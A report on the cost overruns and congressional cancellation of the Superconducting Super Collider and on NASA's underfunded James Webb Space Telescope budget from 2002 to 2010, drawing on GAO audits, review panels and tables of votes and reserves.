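### Interviews with an observer in the room

Because the project's reports were incomplete, GAO had to get much of its information by talking to people. It wanted to know about site investigations, design studies, test results and internal estimates that had not reached the official reports. The department and the association both had their internal review staff sit in on GAO's interviews with project employees.

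GAO objected that people might not speak freely under those conditions, but it could not get the restriction lifted. The laboratory's magnet division was the most restrictive. It stamped documents as confidential or proprietary when they did not qualify, and delayed some so long that GAO had less time to analyze them. Officials removed most of the markings at their final meetings with the auditors.

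We can't know what employees would have said in private, but there were internal estimates worth asking about. In mid-June 1993 the association gave GAO documents listing about $2 billion in potential cost increases. Officials called them very preliminary and said $600 million was more realistic, partly because the baseline had underestimated the association's labor costs by about $200 million. Even the lower figure would have used up most of the remaining contingency, with over 80% of the project still to build.

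### What Congress learned and how it voted

The disclosures reached Congress over 17 months, between votes on whether to continue.

| Date | News reaching Congress | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| April 9, 1992 | GAO testifies that the department has no integrated system for monitoring cost and schedule | |
| June 1992 | | House votes 232–181 to stop the project |
| June 30, 1992 | A department official says GAO's testimony relied on audit work from 1990 | |
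| August 3, 1992 | GAO's rebuttal becomes public | Senate votes 62–32 to protect the funding |
| February 26, 1993 | GAO's audit projects a 50% overrun on construction | |
| May 26, 1993 | GAO testifies that the total will exceed $11 billion | |
| June 24, 1993 | | House votes 280–150 to stop the project |
| June 30, 1993 | The Dingell hearing covers the reserve deficit and poor accounting | |
| August 1993 | A department review warns of a cost of $9.95 billion before the effect of slower funding | |
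| September 30, 1993 | | Senate votes 57–42 to continue |
| October 19, 1993 | | House votes 282–143 to stop the project |
| October 27, 1993 | | Senate votes 89–11 for the bill that ends it |

GAO first warned Congress in testimony in April 1992, but gave no new cost total. It said the effect of cost changes was unknown because the department could not measure it. When the House voted to kill the project that June, the Los Angeles Times' *Super Collider* (1992) still gave the expected cost as $8.3 billion.

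The assistant director of the department's collider office then questioned the warning, telling senators on June 30 that GAO had relied on audit work from 1990. Senator Dale Bumpers asked GAO whether this was true. GAO replied in a letter on July 21 that it had begun the work in December 1991 and was still continuing it, and that its statement remained correct. The letter became public on August 3, according to GAO. Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 446* records that on the same day the Senate set aside an amendment to limit the collider's funds.

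In January 1993 Watkins told Congress that large foreign contributions were doubtful without Japan. He recommended that Congress provide the entire remaining federal share, about $5.5 billion, in a single year. GAO finished its audit on February 12 and released it two weeks later. AIP's *Pessimistic Report Issued by GAO on SSC* (1993) predicted that the collider's opponents would cite the audit for the rest of the year, and noted that the department strongly disputed it.

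In May GAO put the total cost above $11 billion. It added the $1.2 billion of omitted costs and at least $1.6 billion for the Clinton administration's slower construction schedule to the $8.25 billion baseline. Even that total depended on a generous assumption, which the department told the laboratory to make, that Congress would provide whatever the project needed after 1998. The laboratory calculated that it could never finish the collider on $550 million a year, because overhead and inflation would eventually take up most of the money. The President's plan provided about that much in 1995 and only slightly more in the next two years.

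On June 24, the House voted to end the project. AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) gives the result as 280–150, while Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 262* gives it as 280–141.

Six days later John Dingell, chairman of the House energy committee, who had voted against the collider, questioned its managers for eight hours. AIP's *SSC Contract Management is the Focus of Dingell Hearing* (1993) reports that the hearing produced no evidence of outright fraud but did reveal poor accounting, sloppy records and questionable spending by subcontractors on furniture, plants and entertainment. Defense Department auditors said they could not audit many subcontractors' fees because the association had documented its negotiations so badly. Investigators also complained that employees resisted their inquiries. Hazel O'Leary, who had succeeded Watkins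 as Secretary, called the association's management and its attitude to investigators "unacceptable". She began a 30-day review of whether to end, renegotiate or divide its contract, and later decided to bring in a new contractor for construction.

The department's own review followed, from July 13 to July 31. The review committee's 75 members came from the project office, other parts of the department, the national laboratories, the Defense Department and industry. AIP's *DOE Committee Reviews SSC Cost and Schedule* (1993) reports that the committee found the project about 20% complete, with all its top-level milestones met and work that matched the money spent. These findings were more favorable than GAO's on construction, but they relied partly on the project's management and business systems. The committee judged those systems to be of only "marginal usefulness" and said progress was very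 difficult to track with them.

The committee raised the baseline to $8.47 billion to include some contingency that outsiders were supposed to fund, and identified about $1.5 billion in further risks. It warned that the cost could reach $9.95 billion unless managers took significant action. This figure seems lower than GAO's estimate because the committee had no time to consider the President's slower schedule, which would add about $2 billion and bring the total to about $12 billion. The committee also left out spare parts, laboratory operating costs, a second detector and some additional contingency.

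The cost was still in dispute when the Senate debated the collider that September. J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, the project's leading supporter, continued to cite the 1991 estimate of $8.25 billion, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. He said the estimate assumed completion in 2002, although the 1991 plan had the collider finished in 1999. Bumpers predicted that the project could ultimately cost $38 billion. Neither GAO's testimony nor the department's review, both available to senators by then, supported either figure as the cost of construction.

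The Senate voted to continue the project, but with ten more votes against it than the year before, according to AIP's *Back from the Precipice* (1993). House and Senate negotiators restored the money, but the House refused to accept their bill. AIP reports that House members first rejected a procedural move by the collider's supporters, 159–264, and then instructed their negotiators to terminate the project. The Senate accepted the termination a week later.

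### Why Congress cancelled the collider

Many of the politicians involved attributed the cancellation to the federal deficit. Jim Slattery, the Kansas Democrat who wrote the House amendment, told colleagues that the vote was about money and that such projects would worry them less without a $300 billion deficit, according to AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993). George Brown, who chaired the House science committee and supported the collider, gave the Los Angeles Times (1993) a similar explanation in October. *Science* magazine polled House members who had changed sides since 1992. *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat* reports that most of them saw their vote as a necessary attack on the deficit and still approved of the project. Members had some reason to say this to a science magazine, but their answers are consistent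 with what supporters and opponents said elsewhere.

The order of events also limits how much the worst disclosures can explain. The House voted against the collider by 51 votes in June 1992, before GAO published any new forecast. The margin against it grew to 130 in June 1993, after the February audit and the $11 billion estimate, but also after an election and a change of President. The Dingell hearing and the August review followed, and the margin in October was 139. The hearing and review may have hardened opinions in the House, but they changed few votes there. In the Senate, the margin in favor of the collider fell from 30 votes in 1992 to 15 in September 1993.

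In early 1993 O'Leary circulated a draft letter in which President Clinton would ask Japan's prime minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, for $1 billion for the collider. The White House memos about the letter, which Riordan found, became available in 2014. Clinton's advisers recommended against sending it, partly because Japan might conclude that the United States cared more about the collider than about aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent it. Riordan believes the money might have saved the project. It could have covered most of the $1.3 billion shortfall in foreign contributions, though it would not have paid for the slower schedule or the known omissions.

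Historians also point to the end of the Cold War. Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, connects it with pressure to reduce deficits and new priorities for science. He later argued that the project was too large for one country to pursue largely alone. The Reagan administration had promoted the collider as a way to restore American leadership in physics, which made it hard to recruit other governments as equal partners.

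Some of the best support for mismanagement as a cause comes from people close to the project. James Decker was deputy director of the department's Office of Energy Research throughout the collider's existence, and John Marburger chaired the association's board of trustees. At the conference that Riordan described, Decker gave his own account, and the philosopher Robert Crease presented the account of Marburger, who had died. Both accounts, like Riordan's, attributed the cancellation in large part to unresolved management problems. Marburger emphasized appearances. Opponents and oversight agencies kept citing the missing control system as proof of bad management, and neither the department nor the association was prepared for so much public scrutiny.

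CERN's experience shows that a cost overrun does not have to end a project. The estimated cost of its Large Hadron Collider rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, and physicists later used the machine to discover the Higgs boson. But CERN's council of member governments usually worked by consensus and did not vote each year on whether to continue, whereas the Super Collider needed a majority in both houses of Congress every year. The council had also secured firm backing from more than 20 nations before it approved the full project.

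The deficit led the House to look for large projects to cut, but it does not fully explain the collider's cancellation, since the costlier space station faced the same annual fights and survived. The collider was more vulnerable because it had no foreign partners whom a cancellation would offend, its price kept rising, and its managers could not show where the money was going. The Department of Energy admitted in a reply to its Office of Inspector General that the lack of normal reviews had severely hampered its ability to respond credibly to allegations of mismanagement and overruns. Better records would have made its response more believable, but they would also have shown Congress the higher price sooner, which might have led to a smaller machine or an earlier cancellation.

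### How much the United States had spent

By the summer of 1993, crews had dug 11 miles of the 54-mile tunnel. Accounts of spending by the time of the cancellation range from $1.57 billion to about $2 billion. The lower figure comes from the DOE Office of Inspector General and agrees with GAO's estimate of $1.6 billion by the end of September 1993. Riordan uses the higher figure, as did Johnston in the final debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*.

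Texas's money probably accounts for most of the difference. GAO's *Texas's Collider Claim* (1994) reports that the department agreed Texas had invested about $500 million. If the $1.57 billion is federal spending alone, the two add up to about $2.07 billion.

Neither total includes the cost of closing the site. Congress had intended to spend $640 million on construction in fiscal year 1994, but redirected it to ending the contracts. In February 1994 the department estimated the full cost of termination at $695 million, and it had $735 million available from current and earlier appropriations, according to AIP's *Controversy Over Superconducting Super Collider Continues* (1994). If the termination cost doesn't overlap with the earlier spending, the federal government and Texas together would pay about $2.8 billion for the unfinished collider. The department was still negotiating with Texas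 over how much of the state's share it would repay.

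## How NASA approved a Webb budget that could not work, 2002 to July 2008

### From $500 million to $5 billion

In June 1997, less than four years after Congress cancelled the Super Collider, a feasibility report proposed a $500 million successor to Hubble. By July 2008, when NASA formally committed to building the telescope, the expected cost was ten times as high. *The Next Great Observatory* (2011), a hearing briefing paper from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, gives the history.

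| Date | Estimated cost | Planned launch | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | $500 million | 2007 | Feasibility studies |
| 2001 | $1 billion | 2007 or 2008 | Astronomers rank the telescope first among large missions |
| Summer 2002 | $2.5 billion | 2010 | NASA hires the prime contractor |
| March 2005 | $4.5 billion | 2013 | NASA reorganizes the project |
| July 2008 | $5 billion | June 2014 | Confirmation Review |

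The first two estimates were for a telescope not yet designed in detail, so some growth was to be expected. But the cost kept rising even though NASA reduced the mirror's planned diameter from 8 meters to 6.5. In 2002 NASA chose TRW, now part of Northrop Grumman, as prime contractor. During that year's contract negotiations, the project and its prime contractor produced their last full task-by-task cost estimate before the 2010 review.

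In March 2005 NASA raised its estimate of Webb's cost from $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. According to GAO's *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope* (2006), about half of the increase came from a delay of nearly two years. A late decision to launch on a European Ariane 5 rocket accounted for 12 months of the delay, and tight budgets in fiscal years 2006 and 2007 accounted for another 10. Tight budgets were therefore already adding to the telescope's cost. More than a third of the increase came from new requirements and other changes, and the remaining 12% was extra reserves for unexpected problems.

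### The warnings of 2005 and 2006

NASA's senior managers knew they could not easily pay for this. In July 2005 officials told the Agency Program Management Council, which later made the decision at Confirmation, that "something must give if JWST stays in the portfolio". NASA could either relax the telescope's requirements, or give it more money and time and postpone or cancel other missions.

NASA asked two outside teams to examine the project that summer. One, a group of scientists, concluded that a smaller mirror would not save enough money to justify the lost science. It recommended simpler testing and less emphasis on shorter wavelengths, which other telescopes would be able to observe.

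The other team came from NASA's own cost estimators, the Independent Program Assessment Office. In April 2006 it reported that the technical plan was sound but the contingency was too small and came too late. After subtracting liens and threats, the project had only $29 million left for unforeseen problems from 2006 through 2010, or about 1.5%. The team subtracted threats because it thought most would come true. NASA later reversed some budget cuts, which raised the figure to about 3%.

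The contingency for the whole project was about 19%, while the team considered 25% to 30% appropriate. At 25%, the contingency for 2006 through 2010 alone would have been roughly $480 million, not $29 million. The team concluded that the budget was "not viable for a 2013 launch".

GAO published these findings in July 2006 in a report addressed to the committees responsible for NASA. One recipient was Senator Mikulski, who requested the independent review four years later. Congress therefore had a public warning, two years before the Confirmation Review, that the reserve was thin and the launch date doubtful, but it did not get a new estimate of the total cost.

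GAO recommended that NASA approve the project only if its technologies were mature and it had enough money. GAO had already persuaded NASA to drop its plan to commit to the telescope before completing a preliminary design. NASA accepted the recommendations in writing and promised to consider "whether adequate funds are available to execute the program".

NASA largely kept the technical half of this promise. Garth Illingworth, an astronomer who served on the 2010 panel, testified to the House science committee that the project had developed ten major new technologies to the required level by early 2008 (Illingworth 2011, *The Next Great Observatory*). He was more critical of the financial preparation. By 2006 NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, had required high-confidence budgets with proper reserves for all major projects, and for Webb in particular, but the successive heads of the Science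 Mission Directorate had not produced one for Webb by the time of the Confirmation Review.

### Why postponing work was acceptable at first

Before Confirmation, the project planned enough work each year to use all the money available. When a problem arose, managers paid for it by moving less urgent work into a later year. Illingworth calls this "go as you can pay".

The method had some advantages while engineers were still inventing parts of the telescope. Nobody knew how long it would take to get a new kind of mirror or detector working, so nobody could reliably estimate the total cost. A delay would not break any commitment, because NASA had not yet committed to a final cost or launch date. If a year went well, the project could finish more work than if it had held money in reserve. The JWST Independent Comprehensive Review Panel accepted this reasoning and wrote that the main goal before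 Confirmation should be to develop the technology until the remaining cost could be reasonably estimated. The project spent more than $1.5 billion over six years on this phase, an unusually high amount, but the panel thought the money was well spent.

Even then, postponed work typically costs two to three times as much in the end, because other tasks depend on it. If one component is late, for example, the engineers who were going to test it may have to wait or rearrange their schedule. Webb's managers also put off much of the work on the spacecraft, which provides power, communications and propulsion, to concentrate on harder technologies. That reduced the technical risk early but left a large amount of work for later years.

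Once NASA had promised a cost and a launch date, postponing work to keep a year's spending within its limit no longer made sense, because it would raise the total cost and threaten the launch date. The project needed a realistic plan for the remaining work and enough reserve each year to deal with problems without postponing anything.

### The July 2008 Confirmation Review

The Confirmation Review was NASA's opportunity to make that change. Until the project passed the review, the prime contractor was largely limited to design, development and ordering parts with long delivery times. After approval, the contracting officer would tell the company to proceed with what was in effect the whole program.

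The project first presented its budget for the remaining work. The JWST Independent Comprehensive Review Panel later found that the figures were essentially the same as those in the President's budget request for fiscal year 2009, which NASA had developed in 2007 and early 2008 assuming a launch in June 2013. The project's managers had not prepared a new estimate from the individual tasks for the Confirmation Review or for the design reviews that led up to it.

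The numbers were already out of date at the time of the review. Fiscal year 2008 had less than three months left, but the project ended the year nearly $70 million above the amount it had presented.

The budget also did not account for the contractors' record. Northrop Grumman's cost performance index was consistently about 0.8. If that continued, the company's remaining work would cost about 25% more than planned (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). That overrun would use up a 25% reserve on the company's part of the project, leaving nothing for new problems.

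The project's managers also left known threats out of the budget. Soon after the review, the company submitted an overrun of about $90 million. The science directorate described it as a surprise, although the project already knew of the threats behind it and had asked the company for a formal proposal. If the budget had included the project's own estimate of those costs, only the difference between that estimate and the company's figure would have been new.

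The spending plan should also have aroused suspicion. It had spending peak in 2008, the year of the preliminary design review, then fall by 16% in 2009 and reach 58% below the peak by 2011. Spending on NASA projects normally keeps rising after that review. The project explained the early peak by saying that some major parts of Webb had passed their own preliminary reviews earlier. But most of the spacecraft work and a long, complicated period of assembly and testing were still to come.

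The standing review board gave the council its independent assessment. NASA's managers recognized that the reserves were low and the testing budget was optimistic. On the board's recommendation, they moved the launch date from June 2013 to June 2014. The council also added contingency for later years and asked for another review of the project's plan. These steps were sensible responses to the problems the managers had noticed, but the managers still treated the project's own budget as a fair estimate of the work.

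### Large reserves in the wrong years

The council approved the following amounts, in millions of dollars. The baseline is the project budget plus contingency.

| Fiscal year | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation baseline | 439 | 429 | 365 | 304 | 260 |
| Project budget | 376 | 313 | 191 | 156 | 135 |
| Contingency | 63 | 116 | 174 | 148 | 125 |
| Contingency as a share of project budget | 17% | 37% | 91% | 95% | 93% |

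The contingency came to $626 million over the five years, or 53% of the project budget. That was more than twice Goddard's standard of 25%, but the standard applied to each year separately. Only a tenth of the money was available in 2009, and 71% was in the last three years.

The timing was partly a result of the federal budget process. The President had already sent Congress his 2009 request, which did not include enough reserve for Webb. Illingworth thinks this is partly why NASA added so little in the near term. With the new fiscal year less than three months away, it was much easier to promise money for 2011 than to find it for 2009.

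The later money would not have solved the problem, as a simple example shows. Suppose unexpected problems cost 25% of the project budget in both 2009 and 2010, which is the amount Goddard's rule provides for. In 2009 they would cost $94 million, but the project would have only $63 million in contingency, so it would have to postpone $31 million of planned work. The table shows what happens if postponed work costs two or three times as much.

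| Millions of dollars | Postponed work costs double | Postponed work costs triple |
|---|---|---|
| Work postponed from 2009 | 31 | 31 |
| Cost of that work in 2010 | 62 | 93 |
| Left from the 2010 contingency of 116 | 54 | 23 |
| Cost of new problems in 2010 | 78 | 78 |
| Work postponed from 2010 | 24 | 55 |
| Cost of that work in 2011 | 48 | 165 |
| Left from the 2011 contingency of 174 | 126 | 9 |

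In the worse case, a shortage of $31 million in the first year uses up nearly all of the 2011 reserve before any new problems arise that year. The example also favors NASA by assuming that the project's basic budget was correct and that no work was postponed from 2008. The project actually moved $50 million to $70 million of work from 2008 into 2009. Even at its original price, that work could have taken most or all of the $63 million contingency.

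### Two later checks on the baseline

In 2010 the JWST Independent Comprehensive Review Panel compared the baseline with two estimates. The panel made the first by taking the project's budget and adding the threats and liens recorded in July 2008, plus a 25% reserve in every year. The Independent Program Assessment Office had made the second in 2008. The table shows how far the baseline fell short of each estimate, in millions of dollars.

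| Fiscal year | Project budget plus known threats and 25% reserves | NASA's independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 123 | – |
| 2009 | 57 | 70 |
| 2010 | 34 | 45 |
| 2011 | 18 | 73 |
| 2012 | 8 | 134 |
| 2013 | 69 | 121 |
| 2014 | 32 | 153 |
| 2015 | – | 47 |
| Total | 341 | 643 |

Anyone with the project's budget, its list of threats and Goddard's reserve rule could have made the first comparison in July 2008. Almost two-thirds of the $341 million shortfall came in the first three years, when the project most needed the money. In 2011 and 2012 the large contingency nearly covered the gap.

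That calculation relied on the project's own figures for the basic work. The independent estimators, who did not use those figures, found a larger shortfall, mostly in later years. In 2012, for example, contingency made up almost half of the baseline, but the independent estimate was $134 million higher. If the estimators were right, much of the seemingly generous reserve in those years was really needed for ordinary work that the project had left out. NASA had therefore budgeted too little for the early years and also underestimated the cost of the whole project. Moving the existing reserve forward would have corrected only the early shortage.

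The independent estimate was a better guide to Webb's cost than the figure NASA approved, though it was not a prediction of the final total. Adding $643 million to a baseline of nearly $5 billion gives about $5.6 billion, while the 2010 panel expected about $6.5 billion. Some of the later increase came from postponing work that NASA had not funded properly, so the final cost might have been closer to the independent estimate if NASA had adopted it in 2008 and supplied the money on time.

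### How the independent estimate lost its force

Before Confirmation, NASA commissioned two independent cost estimates, one from its own assessment office and one from outside the agency. This gave it the expert advice that good practice requires, but nobody responsible for the budget had to explain why the project's figure was lower than the estimates.

The assessment office's estimate went to the standing review board. The board's chair alone decided what to recommend, and chose a budget below the estimate. The panel's text puts the difference at $0.5 billion, though its yearly figures add up to somewhat more. The panel did not report the chair's reasons. The council, which relied on the board for an independent view, also approved less than the estimate.

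The panel objected that the board had no responsibility for the agency's money, though it did not question the board's integrity. The headquarters Office of Independent Program and Cost Evaluation, which oversaw the estimators, did have that responsibility. The panel thought this office should have been accountable for the estimate and presented it directly to the council.

A proper reconciliation would also have been difficult because the project had no current item-by-item estimate to compare with the independent one. A serious attempt might have exposed this gap, which is one reason to require reconciliation before approval.

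NASA once had a central office that analyzed projects independently and reported to the Administrator. Its work included following projects between major reviews and defending their budget needs to the Office of Management and Budget and Congress. Many experienced people told Illingworth that the central analysis had been valuable. The arrangement ended more than a decade before the 2010 review, before NASA hired Webb's prime contractor. Some NASA employees told the panel they thought the standing review board now did the office's work, but the board met only at milestones and had no permanent staff of analysts following Webb's spending.

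Goddard, which employed the project managers, and NASA headquarters, which funded them, each left much of the checking to someone else. NASA's policy was ambiguous, and Goddard's managers understood it to make headquarters responsible for carrying out the project and therefore for overseeing it. Goddard also had no analysts who could check the project's costs independently.

The Astrophysics Division, which provided the money, had a reason not to look for a higher cost estimate. Its director was trying to maintain a balanced set of missions, and in the most expensive years a 25% reserve for Webb could take $100 million or more, enough to support a small mission. The division may not have had the authority to resolve this conflict. The panel argued that, if so, the division should have formally told its superiors that it could not carry out all its missions with the money available, but the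 division accepted the delays instead.

### A 70% chance or none

NASA's leaders believed they had approved a budget with a 70% chance of success. They expected to launch Webb in June 2014 at a total cost of nearly $5 billion. The JWST Independent Comprehensive Review Panel concluded that NASA had no chance of meeting either the schedule or the yearly budget.

The two judgments differed so widely because the 70% figure was based on a budget that left out known costs. The panel found that the approved contingency could not cover even the known threats and liens, so the plan would fail even if no new problems arose.

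The panel members had hindsight, and "no chance" was their judgment, not a model's output. But strong evidence for it existed in July 2008. The independent estimators had also used a 70% confidence level and found that reaching it would take $643 million more. If their estimate was sound, the approved budget was much less likely to succeed than NASA's leaders believed.

In a letter to the Administrator, panel chair John Casani, who had managed several of NASA's planetary missions, wrote that the project's budget was "badly flawed" and that NASA's analysts had failed to uncover the full problem (Casani 2010). He did not accuse the agency's leaders of knowingly approving a false figure. They had seen part of the problem and added money, which may have made them more confident that they had dealt with it. NASA then put the project's budget into the President's request for fiscal year 2010, so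 the figure sent to Congress rested on the same low estimate.

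## Two years of red reports and the 2010 review of Webb

Webb's managers told NASA headquarters that the telescope was over budget, rating its cost "red" in seven of the nine quarterly reports after the Confirmation Review of July 2008. Senior officials noticed the ratings and found extra money. But they still trusted the flawed budget they had approved, so they treated each shortage as a separate problem. Congress did not get a realistic total cost until a special panel reported in the fall of 2010.

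### How headquarters read the red reports

The first red ratings came within weeks of the Confirmation Review. According to the JWST Independent Comprehensive Review Panel, officials expected them because they knew reserves for 2009 were thin. They also blamed poor cost control by Northrop Grumman, the prime contractor. Either explanation could apply to a project with a sound budget, so an official who believed these explanations would add some money and press the contractor, but would have no reason to ask for a new estimate of the whole telescope.

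NASA therefore worked with the White House budget office and Congress to add money to Webb one year at a time. Senator Mikulski counted an extra $95 million for fiscal year 2009 and $20 million for 2010, according to AIP's *Independent Review Panel Lauds Technical Performance, Faults Management of Webb Space Telescope* (2010). In July 2010 the trade newspaper SpaceNews reported that NASA had given Webb $75 million of economic stimulus money in 2009 to prevent layoffs at contractors. It is unclear whether the senator's $95 million includes that sum.

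The senator's two figures happen to add up to $115 million, the amount by which NASA's independent 2008 estimate had exceeded the approved budget for 2009 and 2010. The comparison is rough because she was counting additions to yearly funding, not to the 2008 baseline, but it suggests that NASA eventually added about as much as its own estimators had said it would need to add for those two years. The money came too late to have the same effect, because by the time each addition arrived, known threats had become liens that used it up, and new threats had appeared.

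### Postponing a $60 million task

The project kept postponing work when money ran short, as it had before Confirmation. The panel found that managers in the Astrophysics Division and at agency level knew this and "tacitly condoned it".

Suppose the $50 million to $70 million of work that the project moved from fiscal year 2008 into 2009 was a single $60 million task. In 2008 the decision looks like good cost control, because the project spends $60 million less that year. In 2009 the task costs $120 million to $180 million, at the panel's rate of two to three times the original price. The delay alone has raised the telescope's life cycle cost by $60 million to $120 million.

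The table follows the extra cost through the contingency that NASA approved in 2008, assuming that no new problems arise.

| Millions of dollars | Postponed work costs double | Postponed work costs triple |
|---|---|---|
| Task postponed from 2008 | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of the task in 2009 | 120 | 180 |
| Contingency for 2009 | 63 | 63 |
| Other work postponed from 2009 | 57 | 117 |
| Cost of that work in 2010 | 114 | 351 |
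| Contingency for 2010 | 116 | 116 |
| Position at the end of 2010 | 2 left | 235 short |

Even in the milder case, one postponed task uses up nearly all the contingency for two years. The $95 million that NASA added in 2009 would have covered that year's shortage in the milder case if it had arrived before managers had to postpone more work, but it would not have been enough in the harsher case.

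The penalty is a rule of thumb that the panel did not measure on Webb. Illingworth called it an average, well established among managers of large technical projects. If the cost tripled for another year, as in the harsher case, the postponed work would cost about $700 million in 2011. That is several times the project's planned budget for that year, so the tripling probably cannot repeat indefinitely. Postponement clearly raised the cost, but nobody can say exactly how much.

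The long-postponed spacecraft shows how the extra cost arises. In the fall of 2010, its critical design review was still months away, but designers had already settled much of the rest of the telescope. They would therefore probably have to fix any remaining problems with heat, vibration or mechanical fit by changing the spacecraft, which the panel warned could be expensive.

### The $90 million surprise

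Northrop Grumman's $90 million overrun in 2008 surprised the science directorate because a problem had to go through several steps before it appeared in the budget. The problems behind the overrun were already on the threat list.

A threat had to become a lien and then an encumbrance before managers could spend money on it. The panel found it unclear when a problem moved from one step to the next, and the directorate had no clear view of the problems still in the process.

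NASA had other chances to learn of such problems. Northrop Grumman presented its lists of threats at monthly status meetings, but the panel thought the project's managers had not recognized how important the lists were. The panel also objected that Goddard had no resident manager at the company's plant, although having one was normal practice and Goddard had done so on other projects. NASA replied that there was a resident office at Ball Aerospace, a subcontractor, and that Northrop Grumman had an East Coast office for Webb, but agreed these arrangements could be better.

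Headquarters officials at the directorate and the Astrophysics Division told the panel they had given the project everything it requested. The project's managers at Goddard said they had never had adequate funding and had little or no reserve. Both accounts could be true, because a project that leaves known threats out of its budget will ask for less than it needs.

### Was Northrop Grumman to blame?

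Many people at NASA thought Northrop Grumman was largely responsible for the overruns. According to the JWST Independent Comprehensive Review Panel, headquarters routinely heard that the project was in trouble and the company was "out of control".

The company's costs had grown by about 45%, according to the panel. But costs grew by about 55% on the work that NASA managed itself, which included the module that holds the science instruments. The panel considered the company's financial performance typical of NASA projects.

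Goddard's grades for Northrop Grumman also conflicted with what headquarters was being told. Part of the company's fee depended on periodic evaluations by NASA. Over 15 evaluation periods, its fees reflected a rating of "Very Good" overall and "Good" on cost. Goddard lowered the cost grades to "Poor/Satisfactory" after Confirmation, but cost determined only 25% of the award fee, or 12.5% of the total fee. NASA was therefore still rewarding the company mainly for its technical work when headquarters most wanted it to control costs.

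Headquarters had some evidence for blaming the contractor. Jon Morse, who directed the Astrophysics Division, told SpaceNews on July 8, 2010 that Northrop Grumman's problems alone would use up the reserves planned for 2011 and 2012. He also mentioned problems with Goddard's instrument module, so by then he did not think the contractor was the only cause. The contractor's overruns may also have been easier to see, because NASA did not require earned value reports on its own work. But stricter control of the company would not have reduced the overruns at Goddard or added the known costs missing from the budget.

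### Many reports and no analysts

Over the nine quarters after Confirmation, the project would have sent out 27 monthly rounds of reports and nine quarterly ones. The panel used the phrase "over reporting and under reviewing" because none of the offices that received these reports had analysts to test them.

An analyst could have learned a good deal from the existing figures. The contractor's cost performance index gave a rough forecast for the rest of its contract. The threat lists showed how much of the reserve the project was likely to need for known problems. At each year's end, an analyst could also have listed the postponed work and estimated its higher cost the next year. In his letter to the Administrator, Casani (2010) wrote that NASA's cost analysts lacked the necessary skill and authority. As a result, he said, nobody demanded corrective action, and poor management practices went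 "unquestioned for too long".

The panel also said that NASA and the project seemed to be "flying blind" without a full estimate built up from the individual tasks. NASA replied that the project had made such an estimate every year since 2002 for its budget submission, but without the direct involvement of the team at Northrop Grumman, the prime contractor. Northrop Grumman's contract accounted for nearly half the budget, so those estimates were a poor substitute for one made with the company.

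### Senator Mikulski's letter

Congress had noticed the trouble by late 2009, almost a year before the panel reported. In their report on NASA's 2010 funding, House and Senate negotiators complained of "ongoing cost overruns and inaccurate phasing of reserves" and said they had approved $95 million in adjustments in the previous six months. They refused to consider any more until NASA explained the overruns. Legislators knew that the reserves were poorly timed, but they still did not know how much the whole telescope would cost.

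NASA sent an explanation, but Mikulski wrote that it gave her "little comfort that the problems are behind us". In April 2010 NASA put the life cycle cost at $5.1 billion, only slightly above the figure it had approved in 2008.

On June 29, Mikulski asked NASA's Administrator, Charles Bolden, for an independent review led by experts from outside the agency, and gave him 30 days to start it. She said the results would be critical to her subcommittee's decision on the 2011 budget. The letter asked for four things:

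- the technical, management and budget causes of the overruns and delays
- an assessment of the plan to finish the telescope, especially its testing and management
- changes that could reduce cost or risk without making the telescope less capable
- the minimum cost to launch, with a date, a yearly budget and adequate reserves

The last request probably mattered most because it required NASA to provide a number. NASA had already answered a demand for an explanation without giving Congress a realistic total. Mikulski, whose state of Maryland was home to Goddard, said her goal was to launch Webb as early as possible at the lowest overall cost. She did not ask whether NASA should cancel it, so the panel looked for the cheapest way to finish the telescope and did not weigh that cost against cancellation.

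When her letter arrived, NASA was already reviewing parts of the project. Webb had passed its critical design review in April, but the standing review board had recommended more tests and a larger budget for 2011. Morse was also setting up a Test Assessment Team under John Casani to look for savings in the testing program. He suggested that the work of the board and the team could meet some of the senator's requests.

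### The panel and its ties to NASA

NASA established the panel in late July, and it first met on August 23. It investigated until September 19, deliberated until October 1 and briefed headquarters on October 22. It delivered its final report on October 29, exactly four months after Mikulski's letter, and NASA made the report public on November 10.

All seven members had worked for or advised NASA.

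| Member | Experience | Connection to NASA or Webb |
|---|---|---|
| John Casani, chair | Managed the Voyager, Galileo and Cassini missions | Jet Propulsion Laboratory; led the Test Assessment Team |
| William Ballhaus | Retired head of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit adviser on space programs | Former director of NASA's Ames Research Center |
| Steven Dorfman | Retired vice chairman of Hughes Electronics, a satellite builder | Served on NASA advisory committees |
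| David Gallagher | Managed the Spitzer Space Telescope project | A deputy director at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| Garth Illingworth | Astronomer at the University of California | Helped develop the original idea for the telescope; chaired a council on its science operations |
| John Klineberg | Former head of satellite and space engineering companies | Former director of Goddard |
| David Schurr | Former NASA comptroller | A deputy division director in the Science Mission Directorate |

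Mikulski had asked for leaders from outside NASA. Casani met that condition only in a narrow sense, because he worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. The members' ties to NASA gave them the knowledge to work quickly, but could also have made them reluctant to criticize colleagues. They still faulted NASA's managers at Goddard, in the science directorate and at headquarters. Any bias was more likely to favor the telescope, which the panel praised warmly.

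AIP counted 66 interviews, but six people appear twice on the panel's list, so the panel spoke to 60 people. They included astronomers, White House budget officials, a member of Mikulski's subcommittee staff, and engineers and managers at Goddard and the contractors. The panel checked its factual findings with the people it interviewed. The Aerospace Corporation supplied technical and cost analysis, but the panel relied mainly on existing data and studies. Illingworth later said that because the panel had only two months, it was impractical to look closely at events before the 2008 Confirmation Review.

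### How the panel reached $6.5 billion

The panel began with two estimates, both of which assumed a launch in September 2015. At the panel's request, Goddard's director had a team prepare the first with the project and Northrop Grumman. The team included current liens, likely threats and a 25% reserve in each year, and arrived at a life cycle cost of $6.0 billion. For the second, the panel started from the project's spring 2010 budget and added the postponed work, the listed threats and liens, and larger reserves for the riskier parts, which brought the total to $6.2 billion.

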